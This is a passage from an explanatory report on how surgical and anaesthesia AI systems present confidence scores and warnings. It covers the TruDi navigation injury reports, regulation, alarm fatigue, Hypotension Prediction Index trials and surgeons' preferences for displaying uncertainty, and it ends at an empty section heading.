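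The explanation that participants read may have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claimed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, a 20-point gap that was twice the actual one. Li and colleagues also gave the explanation and the feedback together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. They assigned people at random within each experiment, but not between the two experiments.

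Surgeons know far more about operating than these participants knew about the photographs they saw, and they have far more to lose. Li and colleagues expect that people may behave more cautiously in high-risk settings. But a surgeon may be just as unlikely to notice a wrong score. An AI that is right 70% of the time has a 38% chance of being right in at least eight of ten operations, so a stated 80% could easily look accurate after ten operations, even if the surgeon learned each time whether the AI had been right.

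A developer might exploit these reactions by inflating a low probability so that more surgeons pause. Li and colleagues discuss proposals to adjust stated confidence to improve people's decisions, but warn that the same technique could manipulate users against their own interests.

### The TruDi navigation reports

A system can give surgeons wrong guidance without showing a confidence score. TruDi is a navigation system that shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where the tip of an instrument is inside the patient's head. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to it. Surgical Robotics Technology's *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology* calls the new planning and navigation components TruSeg and TruPath. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a short route between two points that the surgeon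 chooses.

A Reuters investigation, reprinted as Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found that the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury during the system's first three or so years on the market, when it had no AI. After AI was added, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports alleged that the system had given surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One patient leaked fluid from around the brain, and in another case the surgeon punctured the base of the skull.

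Two patients had strokes after injuries to a carotid artery, one in 2022 and one in 2023. Both sued in Texas, alleging that the AI in Acclarent's TruDi system had contributed. One also alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and both cases were still in progress when it published its investigation in February 2026. The same surgeon performed both operations, and Acclarent had paid him consulting fees. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link between TruDi or its AI and any injury.

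The reports cannot show that AI caused the injuries. The FDA warns that such reports may lack detail, that several can describe the same incident, and that reports alone cannot establish blame. The comparison before and after 2021 also does not account for the number of operations in each period. If surgeons used TruDi ten times as often after the launch, ten times as many reports would not mean the device had become more dangerous.

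It is also unclear how machine learning would have produced the alleged errors. According to the clearance summary that Innolitics reproduces, TruDi locates the instrument with a magnetic field and a sensor in its tip, then draws an icon over a scan taken before the operation. The icon could therefore be in the wrong place because of a tracking error or poor alignment between the scan and the patient, without any fault in the AI. But adding AI features requires changing the software, which can introduce errors elsewhere.

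At least one software change caused a fault in the TruDi navigation system. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) concerns a version that showed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place, and gives the cause as "Software Design Change". It lists 141 units and warns of possible fluid leaks, impaired vision and damage to the base of the skull. Acclarent told customers to stop using the curette with the system until they had installed a corrected version. The recall record does not mention AI, and both lawsuits concern operations to widen the sinuses with a balloon, so the recall does not settle either case. Other systems have had navigation faults too, and the FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* page for this type of device lists a 2024 recall by Stryker.

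TruDi's clearance summary describes no confidence display, and Reuters mentions none in the reports or lawsuits, so this is a case of allegedly wrong guidance rather than a miscalibrated score. The icon marking the instrument's position still has an error that the surgeon cannot see. That error averaged 1.2 mm in simulated use, but it can be much larger if the patient tracker slips, and the icon would look the same.

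Surgeons can check a navigation system directly. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Frameless Stereotaxic Navigation Systems FDA Safety Communication* (2017) relays the FDA's advice to touch a recognisable landmark with the instrument, compare its true position with the one on the screen, and repeat this during the operation. If the display is still wrong after troubleshooting, the FDA advises surgeons to stop relying on it. Surgeons cannot check a confidence score this way, because a single case doesn't show whether 80% was the right probability. Somebody has to check the scores over many operations.

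### Checking the scores after release

A hospital can first run a new system on its own recorded operations, with experts judging each case, before surgeons see any output. If the stated probabilities are wrong, it can ask the developer to recalibrate them on those recordings. The simplest correction adds one constant to every logit so that the average probability matches the observed frequency. This works when the base rate has changed or a different camera shifts all the logits equally. Adding a temperature, which scales the logits, also corrects their spread but requires more data. Neither correction can fix a network that has learned the wrong features.

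The number of cases limits how precisely a score can be checked. Checking whether a stated 80% is right to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 246 cases with that score, each from a different patient. Checking it to within ten points takes about 62.

Scores for rare hazards are even harder to verify. The system described earlier warns in 1,085 of 20,000 checks, and 90 of those warnings (8.3%) are correct. A hospital that performs 300 gallbladder removals a year, with one check in each, would see about 16 warnings a year, of which one or two would be correct. It would take many years to tell whether 8.3% was the right figure, so hospitals would have to pool their data. An incomplete CVS is so common that the same hospital could verify its scores for that within months.

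Someone also has to check for changes over time. Some measures, such as the average score, the share of unclear frames and the number of warnings per month, can be tracked without expert labels. Suppose a hospital does 50 operations a month and normally gets a warning in 20% of them. It would expect 10 warnings a month, and chance alone would almost never produce 19 or more. If a new camera raised the warning rate to 30%, the average would be 15 a month, which is still below 19 and would not look alarming. Over three months, the expected total would rise from 30 to 45, and an equally strict limit would catch the change only about half the time. A lower limit would catch it sooner but would also create more false alarms for staff to investigate.

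Warnings can become less accurate even if their rate stays steady, so the hospital also needs experts to review a random sample of operations. The sample needs to include some operations without warnings, because reviewing only the warnings cannot reveal hazards the system missed. Before releasing a software update, the developer can run the old and new versions on the same labelled recordings and adjust the calibration and the cut-off.

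### What the law requires

In the United States, many devices reach the market without evidence of this kind. Reuters reports that manufacturers do not have to test most AI-enabled devices on patients, because they can cite similar devices that the FDA has already authorised, including ones without AI. For the third version of TruDi, the FDA accepted laboratory and simulated tests and required no clinical data. The clearance letter lists the manufacturer's continuing duties, which include truthful labelling, quality control and reporting adverse events.

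The FDA sets out its more specific expectations for AI in nonbinding guidance. In draft guidance from January 2025, it asks manufacturers to report a device's performance in relevant patient groups, with confidence intervals, and to describe how they will monitor that performance after release. But a confidence interval expresses uncertainty about the device's average performance, not about the score shown for one patient. In 2022 guidance on decision-support software, the FDA warned that people are more prone to automation bias when they have little time to consider other information, as surgeons often do.

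The agency also has fewer people to examine these products. Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 scientists in the agency's main unit for assessing AI in medical imaging left or lost their jobs in early 2025. Former staff said the unit's work included checking whether a model's performance worsened over time. Reuters also cites a study of 60 AI devices linked to 182 recalls, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

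The EU AI Act is more explicit. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale, as software that guides surgery generally does. Manufacturers will have to state the system's accuracy and how it was measured, describe known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and help users interpret the output. Manufacturers will also have to monitor performance after release and design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias.

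These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, in force since 27 July, had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Even then, the Act will not set a maximum calibration error or require a confidence score on the screen.

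## False alarms, alert fatigue and graded warnings

Even a well-calibrated confidence score may help little if staff stop responding to the warnings. Their willingness to respond depends partly on how many earlier warnings were false, which developers influence when they set the alert cut-off.

### Signal detection and the alert cut-off

Signal detection theory describes any detector, whether a person or a program, with two numbers. The separation, written d′, is the distance between the average score of hazardous cases and the average score of safe ones, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the score above which the detector raises an alarm. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the safe scores centre on 0, then

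share of hazards flagged = P(Z > c − d′)

share of safe cases flagged = P(Z > c)

where Z is a standard normal variable. The three alert cut-offs compared earlier, for a hazard present in 1 of every 200 checks, all roughly fit one detector with a d′ of 2.9.

| Alert cut-off | Criterion | Hazards flagged | Safe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.84 | 98% | 20% |
| Middle | 1.64 | 90% | 5% |
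| High | 2.33 | 72% | 1% |

Lowering the criterion for a warning catches more hazards but also causes more false alarms. To catch more hazards with fewer false alarms, developers have to raise d′, a measure of how well the system distinguishes hazards from non-hazards, for instance with a better model or a clearer view.

The theory also gives the best criterion. The detector should raise an alarm when a score is sufficiently more likely in a hazardous case than in a safe one. The required ratio of these likelihoods is the odds against a hazard multiplied by C/B, where C is the loss from a needless pause and B is the gain from a justified one. With odds of 199 to 1 against and B equal to 49 times C, the ratio is 4.1, which puts the criterion at 1.93. Over 20,000 checks, this criterion catches 83 of the 100 hazards with about 530 false alarms. Its net benefit is 72, slightly higher than the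 middle cut-off's 70.

Even with good calibration, lowering the alert threshold to catch more events also produces more false alarms. *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* tested an alarm for patients getting out of bed on public recordings from wearable sensors. The average predicted probability (2.0%) was close to the observed rate (2.1%). With the alert threshold at 0.70, the program caught 87.0% of bed exits and gave 0.7 false alarms an hour. At 0.20, it caught 94.1% and gave 4.0 an hour. Over an eight-hour night, the lower threshold would raise false alarms from about 6 to 32.

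The number of false alarms also depends on how often a system checks and how long a problem must last before the alarm sounds. In half an hour of safe surgery, a program that checks the video once a second would make 1,800 checks and, with a specificity of 95%, wrongly flag 90 of them. Waiting for three flagged checks in a row would reduce false alarms, though errors shared by neighbouring frames could still cause them. *From perception to response*, a review of wearable monitors for hospital patients, likewise attributes alarm burden to thresholds, delays and filtering as well as to the device itself.

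### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, a human-factors researcher, distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is relaxing when it is silent. A surgeon complies by pausing at a warning, and relies on the system by clipping without checking again because no warning appeared.

Experiments show that the effects of false alarms and missed hazards overlap, although in principle false alarms reduce compliance and missed hazards reduce reliance. In 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley asked participants to do a tracking task while an imperfect automated aid helped them watch for system failures. An aid that gave many false alarms harmed overall performance more than one that missed many failures. The false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while the misses appeared to reduce only reliance.

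Surgeons may learn about a system's false alarms more readily than its missed warnings. They can often recognise a false alarm within a minute by looking at the anatomy. A missed bile duct injury may come to light only days later, when the patient falls ill. Surgeons could therefore lose patience with the system's warnings while still being too confident that nothing is wrong when it gives none.

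Relying less on a warning system can protect people when it misses an event. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* (2026) cites a driving study in which false alarms were useful because drivers who had learned to ignore the unreliable system were less affected when it failed to warn of a critical event.

### The cry-wolf effect

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described experiments on how false alarms affect fear in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He told participants to expect an electric shock and then cancelled it. When he threatened them with a shock again, their physical signs of fear were weaker.

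In 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton studied how people respond to unreliable alarms while busy with another task. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, depending on the group. About 90% of participants responded at roughly the rate the alarms were true, a pattern known as probability matching. Most of the rest responded to nearly all the alarms or to nearly none.

Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true wastes information. When 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of error matter equally, someone who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time. Someone who responds to a random 75% of them is right only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5% of the time. The loss is much greater when misses cause serious harm. Of the 1,085 warnings at the middle cut-off, only 90 are true, but each warning justifies a pause. A surgeon who matched would pause at about 8%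 of them, chosen roughly at random, and would catch seven or eight of the 90 hazards.

People do not always behave this way. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* found that participants ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low, and cites other simulator studies in which compliance was similar at different false-alarm rates. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 conflict alerts at US air traffic control centres, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no sign that they ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

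The controllers could see the conflict on their own screens, so they could tell which alerts to dismiss. A surgeon with a clear view of the anatomy can judge warnings in a similar way, but a surgeon under a visual illusion cannot, because a true warning will look as mistaken as a false one.

### Alarm burden

Operating rooms had frequent alarms long before AI. In 2011, Schmid and colleagues counted 8,975 alarms from patient monitors and anaesthesia machines during 25 heart operations, about 359 per operation or more than one a minute. Around 80% led to no change in treatment. A new warning system would have to compete for attention with these alarms, even though most are meant for the anaesthetist.

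More recent counts come mainly from other parts of the hospital. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 monitor alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. An alarm sounded on average every 30 seconds in the two busier departments and every two minutes in the rural one. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites an older week-long count in a children's intensive care unit, where 68% of 2,176 alarms were false, 26% resulted from staff handling the patient or equipment, and only 5.5% led to a change in treatment.

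These percentages measure different things. An alarm may be correct and still need no treatment, for example because the anaesthetist has already given a drug. A high share of alarms without consequences is therefore a sign of unnecessary interruption, but it is not a false-alarm rate.

It is also uncertain how much of the failure to respond comes from fatigue. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers generally expect more alarms to cause more fatigue, but lack evidence for the exact relationship and have not agreed on how to measure fatigue. A small experiment with 30 participants, *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, gives some support for the usual remedy of fitting alarm limits to the patient's condition. Participants with fitted limits had fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them than those with default limits.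 Lower workload was associated with a higher response rate, although workload accounted for only 29% of the variation.

Cosma and colleagues list protection against alarm fatigue among the requirements for live use of AI on surgical video. The best evidence about an AI warning during operations, however, comes from anaesthesia.

### What the Hypotension Prediction Index measures

The Hypotension Prediction Index is not the percentage chance that a patient will develop hypotension. *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated* (Enevoldsen and Vistisen, 2022) explains why the index's published accuracy does not give that chance either.

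The index uses logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of 23 features of the pressure wave through the sigmoid function. The output looks like a probability, but it depends on the mix of cases in the training data. The developers began by selecting episodes of low pressure and periods of normal pressure, so the mix did not reflect how often low pressure occurs during monitoring. If, for example, half of the training samples came before low pressure but only 5% of monitored moments do, correcting for the base rate would turn a stated 85% into 23%.

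The same problem affects the positive predictive value (PPV). The developers reported 93.2% at index values above 39, while a study of heart and blood vessel operations reported 12.6% above 85. Enevoldsen and Vistisen warn that neither figure is the probability that a continuously monitored patient is about to become hypotensive. A meaningful figure would come from following every alarm forward and counting how often blood pressure then fell.

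Enevoldsen and Vistisen mainly criticize how the developers chose examples of "no hypotension". Each came from the middle of a 30-minute period in which mean arterial pressure stayed above 75 mmHg, while the examples of coming hypotension could have any pressure. In the selected data, a pressure below 75 was therefore always followed by hypotension, so a model could appear perfect in that range based on the current pressure alone. Enevoldsen and Vistisen demonstrated the effect with simulated data and found signs of the same selection in most later studies of the index. One study that avoided it found an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.95 in the original work, though it included only 77 episodes.

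Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*, replied with data from 2,022 patients, most of them in surgery. They looked forward from over four million measurements, with no gap between normal and low pressure. For predicting hypotension within five minutes, the index had an AUC of 0.923, compared with 0.957 under the original method, so the bias was small in these data. However, current blood pressure alone had an AUC of 0.932, at least as good as the index.

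Davies and colleagues argue that the result for blood pressure is partly a mathematical artefact. Pressure changes gradually, so a reading close to 65 mmHg is more likely to be followed by one below 65. They also point out that the best pressure cut-off was 72 mmHg, but only 18% of readings of exactly 72 were followed by hypotension within 15 minutes. Treating all of them would mean treating many patients unnecessarily.

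Neither argument shows that the index is better. If the current pressure predicts well for simple reasons, a complex product must predict better to be worth having. An alarm set at 72 would also catch lower readings, which carry more risk than a reading of exactly 72. At their best cut-offs, the index and the pressure had nearly the same sensitivity (87% and 86%) and specificity (84% and 86%).

Pressure explained 77% of the variation in the index, and at 75 mmHg the index could be anywhere from 7 to 98, so it is not simply a copy of the pressure. In a separate analysis, the index classified cases 7.6% better than pressure did, or 45% better when Davies and colleagues gave false alarms ten times the weight. Four of the 14 researchers were employees of Edwards Lifesciences when the work began or during it, another joined the company in 2023, and most of the others had received money from it.

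Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024) maintained their criticism in *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*. In an observational study during noncardiac surgery, the alarm at 85 was only as effective as simple pressure thresholds at predicting hypotension (*The Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension*).

### Did the alerts change anything?

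An alert that predicts no better than a simpler alarm can still be useful if it prompts the anaesthetist to act in time. Two randomised trials in 2020 had different results.

In *Effect of a Machine Learning–Derived Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension*, Wijnberge, Geerts and colleagues (2020) assigned 68 patients at one Amsterdam hospital to standard care or to the index with a treatment protocol. *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* reports that the median time with low blood pressure was 8.0 minutes with the index and 32.7 minutes without it. Episodes of high blood pressure did not increase, according to OR Manager's *Effect of AI early warning system for intraoperative hypotension* (2020).

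Maheshwari and colleagues (2020) found no such benefit in a trial of 214 patients. Their main measure was how far blood pressure fell below 65 mmHg, averaged over the whole operation. The median was 0.14 mmHg in both groups. About half of the alerts were not followed by treatment. The researchers suggested that this was because the warning came too late, the protocol was too complicated or anaesthetists ignored the alerts.

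The result doesn't prove that the anaesthetists suffered from alert fatigue. Leaving a false alert untreated is the right decision, and the trial could not show how many alerts were false. There was also little hypotension to prevent. In the Amsterdam trial, the same measure was 0.44 mmHg with standard care and 0.10 mmHg with the index. The control patients in the larger trial were already doing almost as well as the Amsterdam patients who had the index.

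Later trials mostly support the claim that care guided by the index reduces hypotension. *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries* pooled 11 trials with 789 patients and found that such care shortened hypotension by an average of 16 minutes. *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension*, a 2026 trial, analysed 96 women having planned caesareans. Those in the index group had much less hypotension and less nausea and vomiting.

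In these trials, the anaesthetist received the alert together with a protocol for choosing the treatment and a reason to pay closer attention to blood pressure. Enevoldsen and Vistisen suggest that an ordinary alarm at 75 mmHg might achieve the same. An ordinary alarm that sounds too late does not seem to help. In a trial of 1,598 patients, extra alerts once systolic pressure had dropped below 80 mmHg did not reduce hypotension.

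A better test would give the control group the same protocol without the index. A pilot trial in major face and jaw surgery, *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy reduces duration*, compared standard care, the protocol alone, and the protocol with the index. Patients with the index had about 7 minutes of hypotension, compared with 46 under standard care. But that difference combines the effects of the protocol and the index, and with 25 patients planned for each group, the trial had little power to separate them.

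Reducing low blood pressure during surgery has not clearly improved recovery. *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 917 patients at 28 hospitals, in which anaesthetists in the index group were to act when the index exceeded 80. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of the index group and 7.0% of the standard-care group. The confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 0.54 to 1.49, so using the index could have nearly halved the risk or raised it by about half. Overall complication rates were also similar (31.9% with the index and 29.7% with standard care).

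The trial did not record blood pressure during the operations or how often anaesthetists followed the protocol, so its result could mean that they ignored the alerts, that the alerts did not reduce hypotension or that reducing hypotension does not protect the kidneys. *Year in Review 2025* describes a smaller trial in lung surgery that provides weak evidence for the last explanation, since few patients had kidney injury. The index reduced hypotension, but kidney injury occurred in 5 of 75 patients with the index and 3 of 71 without it.

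The manufacturer, Edwards Lifesciences, set up its own trial to show fewer complications after surgery. The registry entry, *Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) SMART-BP Trial*, lists 407 patients and the status "terminated".

### Likelihood alarms

An ordinary alarm gives the same signal for a 3% risk as for a 60% risk. A likelihood alarm varies the signal with the level of risk, for example by using different colours or words, so people can respond strongly to some warnings but not all.

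Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz introduced the idea of graded alarms in 1988. Participants in their experiment did a tracking task while also watching four numbers and deciding whether these indicated a signal. A simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was, using either colour or synthetic speech. Participants used the stated likelihood in their decisions, and the graded alarms could help them divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load.

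Wiczorek and Manzey compared graded and ordinary alarms in 2014, again with two tasks at once. Some participants could check the underlying data before responding and others could not. With graded alarms, participants trusted the system more, complied with its alarms more often and did better on both tasks. Being able to check the data improved responses to both types of alarm, but checking worsened performance on the other task only when the alarms were ordinary. A surgeon can usually check the anatomy before responding to a warning, and this also takes time away from operating.

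The surgical warning can be graded using the counts from the earlier table of cut-offs. A red warning appears when the score is above the high cut-off, and an amber one when it is between the middle and high cut-offs.

| Signal | Checks | Actual hazards | Probability of a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 269 | 70 | 26% |
| Amber | 816 | 20 | 2.5% |
| None | 18,915 | 10 | 0.05% |

With thresholds of 2% for a pause and 17% for conversion, a red warning justifies either action, but an amber warning justifies only a pause. The ungraded warning, at 8.3%, did not distinguish between these two cases.

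In the table, if surgeons ignored every amber warning, they would miss 20 hazards but avoid 796 needless pauses, and the net benefit would fall only from 70 to 66. It would be far worse if they responded to red warnings only as often as those warnings are correct. They would then pause at about a quarter of them and catch only 18 of the 70 hazards that red warnings flag. Grading helps most if it persuades surgeons to respond to every red warning, even though three out of four are false.

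Hospital data suggest that staff still respond quickly to the highest grade of alarm when alarms are frequent, although these alarms are graded by severity, not likelihood. In the Swedish emergency departments, the median time to confirm an alarm was 11 seconds for high-severity alarms and 132 seconds for low-severity ones. An extra 100 alarms an hour was associated with a delay of about 0.8 seconds for high-severity alarms and 21 seconds for low-severity ones. Staff took nearly 15 minutes or more to confirm a quarter of the low-severity alarms, which during an operation could be long enough for a surgeon to clip and cut the duct.

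Staff may also handle lower-grade warnings reliably when they have enough time. *Real time remote symptom monitoring during chemotherapy for cancer* reports a European trial in which patients' answers to symptom questionnaires could trigger red or amber alerts. Clinicians viewed 85% of the red alerts within the 30-minute target and 95% of the amber ones within eight hours. They referred patients to an acute cancer service after 1,207 red alerts and 507 amber ones, so ignoring the amber alerts would have missed about 30% of those referrals.

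## Ways of showing uncertainty to an operating surgeon

A red or amber warning gives the surgeon a rough idea of how likely a hazard is. A screen can show more detail, such as a percentage or the exact place where the model's uncertainty is highest. But the surgeon has to take this in while watching the tissue and moving the instruments, so every extra detail draws some attention away from the operation.

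### Five formats compared

Suppose a program outlines the carotid artery during the removal of a pituitary tumour, with a calibrated confidence of 80%. A designer could show this confidence in at least five ways.

| Format | Example | What it keeps | What it loses | Cost in attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage for each structure | "Carotid: 80%" | The overall figure and the differences between structures | Where along the outline the model is unsure | A glance, or longer if the number is far from the anatomy |
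| Colour map over the anatomy | Blue where certain, yellow-green where uncertain | The location of the uncertainty | Exact values | No need to look away, but the colour covers tissue |
| Verbal label | "Carotid: probable" | A rough level | Differences within each level | One word to read or hear |
| Frequency | "8 of 10 such outputs were right" | The figure and what it counts | The location of the uncertainty | A whole sentence to read |
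| No output below a cut-off | No outline below 70% | Whether the score passed the cut-off | The score itself, and any outline below the cut-off | None, unless the surgeon has to work out why the outline is missing |

The percentage and the colour map can come from the same pixel probabilities. In the earlier example of a duct with 94% average certainty, a map would also have shown the 55% along the edge. But the designer decides where the colours change, and a sharp change could look like a tissue boundary. Red and green would be a poor pair, because about one in twelve men of European descent have trouble telling them apart. If the map covers only the outlined structures, an artery that the model missed gets no colour, just as it gets no percentage.

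A verbal label is quick to read, but one surgeon may take "probable" to mean 60% and another 90%. Labels are especially hard to word for rare hazards. In the earlier example, a red warning meant a 26% chance of a hazard. "Probable hazard" would overstate that chance, and "hazard unlikely" could lead the surgeon to carry on. "Possible bile duct: pause and check" avoids the problem by naming the action. The system could also speak the label so that the surgeon need not look away. However, speech would compete with alarms and the team's conversation.

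A frequency can show how much evidence supports a figure. If "8 of 10" is a literal count of past outputs, the true rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. For "800 of 1,000" it would be between about 77% and 82%. But "8 of 10 such outlines" is ambiguous, because "such" could cover every carotid outline, only those with a similar score, or only those from the same hospital, and the frequency might differ for each.

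If the display hides outlines that score below a cut-off of, say, 70%, the surgeon can't tell an outline at 71% from one at 99%. An outline whose score wavers around the cut-off will also blink on and off. Two cut-offs can prevent this, for instance by showing the outline once the score rises above 75% and removing it only when the score falls below 65%. A missing outline could mean that the score is too low, that the structure is not in view or that the system has crashed. Showing a "cannot assess" message when the score is too low would distinguish that case from the other two.

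### What 47 neurosurgeons preferred

In an October 2026 survey, Khan and colleagues asked 47 neurosurgeons in 12 countries to judge five additions to an AI outline. Two-thirds of the respondents were consultants or attending surgeons, and 33 worked in the United Kingdom or the United States. They all saw the same still image from a pituitary operation, with the additions in random order, and rated each addition from 1 to 5 on five statements. The table shows the ratings for two of these statements and the overall mean.

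| Addition to the outline | What it displayed | "Shows me how accurate the AI prediction is" | "Useful to my surgical or educational goals" | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | Colours for the certainty within each structure | 4.32 | 3.96 | 4.18 |
| Certainty score | One percentage for each structure | 4.38 | 3.85 | 4.08 |
| Scene similarity score | A percentage for the likeness to the training images | 4.11 | 3.70 | 3.80 |
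| Nearest neighbours | Two similar training images | 3.64 | 3.49 | 3.68 |
| Saliency map | Colours for the areas that most influenced the model | 3.53 | 3.38 | 3.62 |

The surgeons rated the certainty map and the certainty score about equally, and both significantly above the other three. When they ranked all five together with the plain outline, the two certainty displays again ranked highest. The saliency map and the nearest neighbours did not rank significantly above the plain outline, so the surgeons did not always welcome more information. One surgeon complained that a saliency map shows which parts of the image influence the model but not "whether it's confident about its predictions".

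Surgeons disagreed about using the certainty map during surgery. Some found it cluttered or thought it would obstruct their view. Others valued it because it showed where to be careful, such as at the inner border of the carotid artery, or where to use another tool. A Doppler probe, for example, can detect blood flow in an artery that the surgeon cannot see.

Many surgeons liked the certainty score because they could read it quickly. But the percentages appeared in a legend, and several disliked having to look away from the anatomy to read them. One surgeon described an anchoring effect, in which the surgeon judges a score by the scores around it. An 80% might seem acceptable beside scores in the 60s and unacceptable beside scores in the 90s. This comparison could mislead, because the risk of drilling near the carotid artery does not depend on how certain the model is about the optic nerve.

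Another surgeon asked, "is 75% certain good enough to allow you to drill next to carotid?" A surgeon cannot decide this from the display without a threshold for how much certainty is enough to act. Even with a threshold, the display gives an average certainty for the outlined pixels, which is not the probability that the drill's path is clear.

The respondents asked for a way to combine the map and the score or to switch between them. They thought numbers were more practical during an operation and visual displays more useful for training afterwards.

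The researchers drew the colours in all the displays by hand and chose plausible percentages rather than computing them, so no respondent saw a score change as smoke filled the view or a high score on a wrong outline. The respondents were not operating either, which probably made the displays seem less demanding than they would be in use. The surgeons agreed most strongly that the certainty score showed how accurate the AI was, even though its percentages were invented.

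The survey measured preference rather than performance, and surgeons may like a display that slows the operation or makes a wrong outline more convincing. The respondents may also have been keener on AI than most surgeons. They volunteered in response to notices from professional groups and on social media, and 70% used AI at least once a month.

### Percentages against frequencies

The survey did not include a frequency. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) compared a frequency with percentages in an experiment on 50 people untrained in diagnosing skin cancer. Each participant judged 15 images of skin lesions, three of which showed melanoma. They answered, saw the AI's answer and answered again, rating their own confidence from 0 to 100 each time. The AI was right on 12 of the 15 images.

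The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups of about a dozen each. One group saw only the AI's answer. Another also saw its raw probability, a third saw the answer with its calibrated probability, and the last saw the answer with a frequency based on the calibrated probability. Calibration lowered the AI's average stated confidence from 88% to 80%, which matched its accuracy on these images.

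Calibration alone made little difference. People who disagreed with the AI should have been more willing to switch to its answer when it was more confident, but neither the raw nor the calibrated percentage had this effect. But the two percentages differed by only eight points on average, and the groups may have been too small to reveal a modest benefit. In the larger experiments by Li and colleagues, miscalibrated scores led to worse decisions.

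People who saw the frequency did switch more often when the AI's confidence score was higher, and they adjusted their own confidence more sensibly. When a participant and the AI gave the same wrong answer, the participant's confidence rose by 13 points with no score and by 10 with the raw percentage, but fell by 2.5 with the frequency. Among people who first disagreed with the AI but ended with the right answer, confidence fell by 13 points with the calibrated percentage and rose by 1 with the frequency.

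Showing confidence as a frequency did not stop people from following bad advice. When the AI was wrong, participants who had started with the right answer switched to the wrong one in 12 of 21 cases with the frequency, 14 of 23 with the calibrated percentage, 12 of 24 with the raw percentage and 8 of 18 with no score. These differences could easily be due to chance. One of the AI's three mistakes had a raw confidence of 94%, so following the AI more closely when its confidence was high would have led to the wrong answer in that case.

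Cao and colleagues tested much more complicated wording than "8 of 10 such outputs were right". For a calibrated confidence of 72%, it stated that out of 100 similar samples the AI would predict 72 to be benign, and 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. This applies the 72% twice. Calibration supports the simpler statement that of 100 such images the AI called benign, about 72 were benign. The benefit may have come from the frequency format, but the long sentence may also have slowed people down, or the 51 may have made the AI look less reliable. Participants did not feel they understood the frequency any better than the percentages. A surgeon with a bleeding vessel on the screen is unlikely to read a sentence containing four numbers.

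### When showing uncertainty lowers confidence

People can also become less sure of their decisions when they see how uncertain a prediction is. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a planning tool on 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom drew up shift plans. The tool forecast patients' care needs and staff absences over the next 30 days. One version showed each forecast as a single line. Another added a shaded band for the 95% prediction interval, which should contain the true value 95% of the time. A third also compared past forecasts with what had happened.

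On a seven-point scale, the staff rated their confidence in their decisions at 5.00 with the line alone and 3.94 with the band. Their rating was 4.44 with the record of past forecasts, but the increase from 3.94 could be due to chance. The staff always used that version last, so practice may also have helped.

People should be less sure of a decision based on a doubtful forecast, so lower confidence is not necessarily harmful. In this study, however, staff identified the days that needed action about equally well with and without the band, and their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did. The researchers drew the bands by hand and tested how well people read the forecasts. They did not assess the resulting shift plans, so the study cannot show whether the loss of confidence would lead to better or worse staffing.

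Many participants also misread the band. When asked for the most uncertain day, they often chose the day when the band was highest instead of the day when it was widest. Scores on the questions about uncertainty averaged between 0.28 and 0.50, where 1 is perfect, compared with at least 0.94 on the question about which days needed action. An explanatory note did not solve the problem.

One planner asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" The neurosurgeon had the same difficulty with the 75%. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest replacing the band with coloured risk categories, a text warning when uncertainty passes a threshold, or details that appear only on request. They also recommend showing a suggested action beside the uncertainty, such as scheduling extra staff. A surgical equivalent would be "duct edge unclear: change the camera angle".

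### False precision and permission to cut

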